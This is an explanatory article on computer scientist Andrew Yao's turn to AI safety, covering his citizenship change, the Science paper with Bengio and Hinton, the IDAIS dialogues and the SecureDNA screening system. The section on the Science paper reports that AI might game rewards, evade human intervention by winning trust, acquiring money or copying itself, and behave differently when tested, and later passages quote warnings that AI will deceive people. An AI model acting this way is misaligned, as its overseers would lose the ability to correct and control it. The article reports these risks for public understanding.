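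The same guide quotes him on the dangers of AI, four years before he began to warn about them in public. He expected ethical and legal problems, for example with self-driving cars, but saw no need for fear. He believed people were intelligent enough to keep new technology under control, and was "quite optimistic" about the long-term development of AI in China.

Yao heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute outside the university that bears his given name. It dates from about 2020 and has since hosted meetings on AI safety. The CV on his Tsinghua University page doesn't list this post, but it does list his newest one, dean of Tsinghua's College of AI since April 2024. The college gave AI its own place in the university's structure, much as Yao had advocated when he started the Zhi Class. He also remains dean of IIIS.

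### Academy membership and citizenship

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's highest scientific body, elected Yao as a foreign member in 2004, when he was a US citizen. He received permanent residence in Beijing the following year.

The IRS's *Quarterly Publication of Individuals, Who Have Chosen To Expatriate*, published on 27 October 2015, includes Yao, his wife Frances and Chen Ning Yang. It lists people whose details reached the IRS between July and September, but doesn't include the dates they gave up citizenship. Yang later said he had done so on 1 April 2015, so Yao may also have done so some months before the list came out.

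Lei (2017), in *杨振宁姚期智回应为何放弃外国国籍*, reports that Yao and Chen-Ning Yang applied in late 2016 to become full members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. No foreign member had ever made this change, so the Academy had to write new rules. Yao's CV dates his full membership to 2016, and the Academy announced the change on 21 February 2017. According to China Daily's *Nobel laureate, Turing Award winner become Chinese citizens, join CAS* (2017), they were the first overseas scientists to give up a foreign citizenship and join.

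Xinhua's *Nobel laureate, Turing Award Winner Become Chinese Citizens* (2017) reports the Academy's announcement, which gave no reasons for the change of citizenship. Yao told Lei that he was extremely pleased and proud to be "a hundred percent Chinese" again, and that training young people at Tsinghua was the most meaningful work of his life. He didn't explain why he had made the change then, after more than ten years in Beijing.

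Many people online were hostile. Global Times' *Yang Zhenning courts controversy* (2017) describes thousands of comments, many accusing Yang, then 94, of coming home for the pension. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, defended both men as "national treasures". The accusation fits Yao poorly, since he moved at 57 and had taught in Beijing ever since.

### Xi Jinping's letter

In June 2024 Yao wrote to China's leader, Xi Jinping, about his 20 years of teaching and research at Tsinghua, and expressed his determination to contribute to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" (Mo and Yan, 2024, *Xi urges more contributions to education*). In his reply, as reported in Xinhua's *习近平给中国科学院院士、清华大学教授姚期智回信* (2024), Xi praised Yao for turning his love of the country into service and for his results in teaching and research. He asked Yao to keep looking for ways to train innovative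 people within China, to promote work across disciplines, and to help the country become self-reliant in science and technology.

By then Yao had been warning about extreme risks from AI for some months, and his paper with Bengio and Hinton had appeared in *Science* only weeks before. Xi's friendly letter praised Yao's work as a teacher and scientist and asked for more Chinese talent and technology. The published text doesn't mention AI safety, and the only reference to AI is in Yao's job title, which Xinhua added as background. The letter therefore doesn't show that Xi supported the warnings, though he may well have known about them. It does show that Yao remained in good standing after giving them.

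## How did he come to work on AI safety?

When Yao opened his Shanghai institute in about 2020, he talked about AI mainly as a field in which China had to catch up. He told the Shanghai news service 看看新闻 that truly general AI, which might one day prove new theorems, was still very far off. He also said that whoever mastered AI would gain a huge economic advantage. Because China was weak in basic research, he said, it needed to bring in leading scientists and learn to train the best doctoral students itself.

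When the interviewer raised the subject of danger, Yao said he didn't want to end up surrounded by robots cleverer than himself. He said there was still time to take precautions, and that the designers of such machines would need a mathematical method to stop them from harming people.

Yao's next known public comments on the risks came on 10 June 2023, in a conversation in Beijing with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. According to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), Yao wanted countries to agree on how to govern AI before anyone built general AI or an arms race began. He seemed to worry less about the machines than about their owners, who might use complicated programs to change people's behaviour without those people noticing.

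No known statement by Yao explains what changed his mind. It may have been ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and its successor GPT-4. The timing fits, and Russell discussed both at the Beijing event. Yao had already wanted precautions in 2020, so what changed was mostly the timescale. By July 2025 he thought that general AI was arriving faster than expected, as Jin (2025) reports in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. He was also concerned that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. For example, Borůvka's method for connecting cities is proven to always find the cheapest network, but nobody has a comparable proof about how a large language model will behave.

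Yao also does research that makes such models more capable. His publication list at Tsinghua University includes recent papers on multi-step reasoning by language models and on selecting mathematical texts to train them.

### The paper in *Science*

In October 2023 Yao put his name to much stronger warnings in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Yao is third of its 25 authors, after Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. It is a consensus paper, so readers can't tell which parts most closely reflect his own views.

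The argument starts with companies' efforts to build AI systems that pursue goals on their own. Developers train a system by rewarding it, but the reward rarely captures everything they want, so the system may learn to earn the reward without doing what they intended. Training also never covers every situation the system will meet. A capable system that ended up with a bad goal might try to avoid human intervention by winning people's trust, acquiring money or copying itself to servers around the world.

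People might also give up control without any scheming by the AI. If checking an AI's decisions is slow and expensive, companies and armies that insist on it may lose to competitors that don't. Bengio and colleagues warn that either route could lead to an irreversible loss of control and, at worst, human extinction. They don't give a probability, but they want governments to prepare for AI that, within this decade or the next, could outperform people in many critical areas.

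"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls on technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It cites estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. It argues that developers of the most powerful systems, like aircraft makers, should have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. It also argues that governments should be ready to license such systems or halt their development. Under its proposal, the strictest rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, so people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on the rules.

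The safety case is the hardest of these proposals to carry out. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, and that an advanced system might behave differently when tested. If so, developers may not be able to make an honest safety case for the most capable systems, and the requirement would amount to a ban until research caught up.

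### Five meetings

Yao was also one of four scientists who convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. The others were Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. The meeting took place near Oxford from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute. In a joint statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories warned that AI may threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register powerful models and to shut down any system that crossed agreed red lines, along with all its copies. In a much milder comment of his own, Yao stressed the need to "work together as a global community to ensure the safe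 progress of AI".

He also signed the next two statements, according to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed specific red lines, including that no AI system should help anyone make weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they asked countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

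Yao gave his bluntest known warning between those two meetings, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes him as saying that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people using them.

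The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI that deceives people. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute was a partner, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The participants called for international cooperation to keep advanced AI under human control. Yao had raised the subject of deception earlier that year. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people."

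In April 2026 the group met in London, and Yao signed again, as Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports. The main concern was more immediate this time. The signatories expected criminals and terrorists with very few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and biological weapons soon after. They wanted governments and developers to agree, in law, on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and they wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text.

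Yao was also a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments and the public. He sits on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which sets priorities for AI safety research.

### Screening DNA without reading it

The demand for DNA screening was related to Yao's own work. Laboratories order custom DNA from companies or make it on benchtop machines, and someone could use the same technology to build a virus that starts a pandemic. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe SecureDNA, a free system that checks every order of 30 or more DNA letters against a database of known hazards. Yao was one of the five people who conceived the study.

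The system has to protect two secrets. An order may contain a customer's trade secrets, and a detailed list of hazards could help someone to build a weapon or evade the screening. An obvious solution is to turn each fragment of DNA into a code that nobody can reverse, and to compare only the codes. But anyone who knows how to make the codes can run likely fragments through the same procedure until one matches. So SecureDNA adds a secret key, which it keeps on separate key servers:

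1. The DNA maker cuts the order into short overlapping fragments, disguises each one with a random number and sends them to the key servers.
2. The key servers apply the secret key to the disguised fragments and return them.
3. The DNA maker removes the disguise, which leaves a code that depends only on the fragment and the key.
4. The DNA maker sends these codes to the database, which holds the codes of hazardous fragments, made with the same key.
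5. If any codes match, the database tells the DNA maker to refuse the order, unless the customer has permission to work with that hazard.

The first three steps are like sending someone a locked box, having them add a second padlock and send it back, and then taking off the first padlock.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| DNA maker | The order and whether it matches a hazard | The list of hazards |
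| Key servers | How many fragments to process | The order, its codes and the hazards |
| Database | The order's length, its codes and any matches | The DNA letters of the order and of the hazards |

A thief who stole the key could uncover both secrets, so each server holds only a share of it. With five servers, for example, any three can do the work together, but two can learn nothing about the key. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so the thief would have to break into three of them before the next change.

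This applies a specialised form of secure multi-party computation, a field Yao helped found in 1982, to a catastrophic risk. Like the millionaires in Yao's problem, who compare their fortunes without revealing them, the DNA maker and the database compare an order with a list of hazards. The 2024 version didn't yet use all of this secrecy, because every hazard in its database was already public.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA from companies in the United States, Europe and China. It would have refused 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. But DNA makers can choose not to use it, which is why the London signatories wanted screening to be mandatory. AI tools that design proteins are a harder problem, because they may one day produce dangerous sequences that resemble nothing in the database. Baum and colleagues expect that screening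 will eventually fail to catch such designs.

### Can mathematics limit what AI can do?

In July 2026 Yao returned to the World AI Conference and spoke about the power and limits of AI. In *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具*, 胡 (2026) reports him saying that AI, however much data it has, is still a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It therefore can't solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

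The proof supposes that someone has a program that can always tell whether a program will stop or run for ever. They could then write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and does the opposite. The second program runs for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops otherwise, so the prediction is wrong in both cases.

This limit holds for any AI that runs on a computer, but it offers people little protection. They have no general method for the halting problem either, so AI could surpass them without solving it. The limit also makes AI harder to control because, by similar reasoning, nobody can write a checker that correctly decides, for every program, whether it will ever take some harmful action. The mathematical method Yao had hoped for in 2020 would only work on machines built so that people can prove they will not take such an action.

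Yao's next example was ElGamal encryption. According to 胡's report, he said that it rests on solid mathematical assumptions and has been proved to resist attack by any computer system, including AI. ElGamal uses the remainders of powers, like Blum and Micali's generator. Here is an example with powers of 3 and remainders after division by 7:

1. Alice picks a secret power, 2. Since 3² is 9, she publishes the remainder, 2.
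2. Bob picks his own secret power, 4. Since 3⁴ is 81, he sends her the remainder, 4.
3. Bob raises Alice's published 2 to the power 4, which gives 16, and takes the remainder, 2, as a mask. To send her the number 3, he multiplies it by the mask and sends 6.
4. Alice raises Bob's 4 to her secret power, 2. This also gives 16, so she gets the same mask, divides 6 by 2 and reads 3.

An eavesdropper sees everything except the two secret powers. Finding the mask is easy with numbers this small, but no one has publicly shown that it is easy with the huge primes used in practice. The proof shows that anyone who could learn something about the message could also solve a problem about these masks, but the hardness of that problem remains an assumption.

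"Any computer" is too strong, because the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could find the secret powers efficiently, which would break ElGamal. Yao knows this field well, and in the same speech he predicted significant progress in quantum AI within five to ten years, so his statement may have been more careful than the report's version. His other example, quantum key distribution, is stronger because its security relies on physics. An eavesdropper who measures the particles carrying the key disturbs them, and the users can detect this, although real equipment may have other flaws.

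AI might also find a better attack that runs on ordinary computers. In the London declaration, which Tsinghua AIR published, the signatories wrote that the most advanced AI can already find and exploit flaws in the world's most closely examined software, including every major operating system and browser. Those flaws are programming mistakes, and finding them doesn't solve the mathematical problems behind encryption. But people trust a hardness assumption largely because experts have failed to solve the problem, and that trust would weaken if AI began to find mathematical attacks the experts had missed.

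Yao's other remarks that week differed on how far AI could go in science. The day before the speech, he said that AI would be completely different in five years and might become a scientist in its own right, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, according to 愛傳媒's *圖靈獎得主上海論AI未來 姚期智：機器正成「科學家」人類須重新定位角色* (2026). After the speech, he said that AI would not replace scientists like Einstein in the foreseeable future because it could not yet create new concepts. He may have meant that AI will do most kinds of research but not the most original, though that limit may not last long if AI changes as quickly as he expects.

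### Has he influenced Chinese policy?

Groups that campaign on AI safety often cite Yao as a sign that China takes the risks seriously. MIRI, an American non-profit that wants to stop the race to superhuman AI, includes him in its list of promising signals. That is good evidence of Yao's views, but not of what the Chinese government will do.

Singer and colleagues provide better evidence, from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Yao helped build it, and he gave a keynote speech at the launch, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*. Singer and colleagues find the association's claim to have government support credible, and they think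 a speech by Xi Jinping suggests it may be influencing China's leaders.

But they found that the network mainly represents China abroad. It did not test advanced models itself, and by June 2025 it had not led to substantial safety rules at home. They suspect the government supports it largely to have a place in international discussions, while economic growth remains the priority.

Yao's own influence is even harder to isolate. Two of his Tsinghua colleagues in the group have more direct political connections: Xue Lan advises China's cabinet, and Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. In July 2024, the month of Yao's "new species" speech, the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. They didn't say which risks they meant, and there is no evidence that Yao prompted the decision.

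The word "safety" can mislead, because Chinese regulators have often used it to mean control of political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that the AI company Zhipu regularly sends people to international safety meetings. When the researchers asked Zhipu's model about exchange programmes for Uyghurs, it described none and only praised the government's work to preserve minority cultures.

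Some scientists may also speak about AI risk mainly to look farsighted. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter article about three of Yao's peers, treats this as plausible, especially for people whose involvement is recent and slight. But it rejects the idea that such statements are made to impress foreigners, because many were speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences. Neither motive fits Yao well, since he has organised meetings for years and helped to design a working safety system, and he gave his starkest warning in Shanghai.

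A more serious objection is that the dialogues change very little. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security policy centre at Yao's own university, complains that experts sign declarations at one conference after another, but fierce competition resumes as soon as the panels end. The London signatories nearly conceded this two and a half years after the first meeting, when they wrote that AI was still outpacing the world's ability to prepare and that existing safeguards were "far from adequate".
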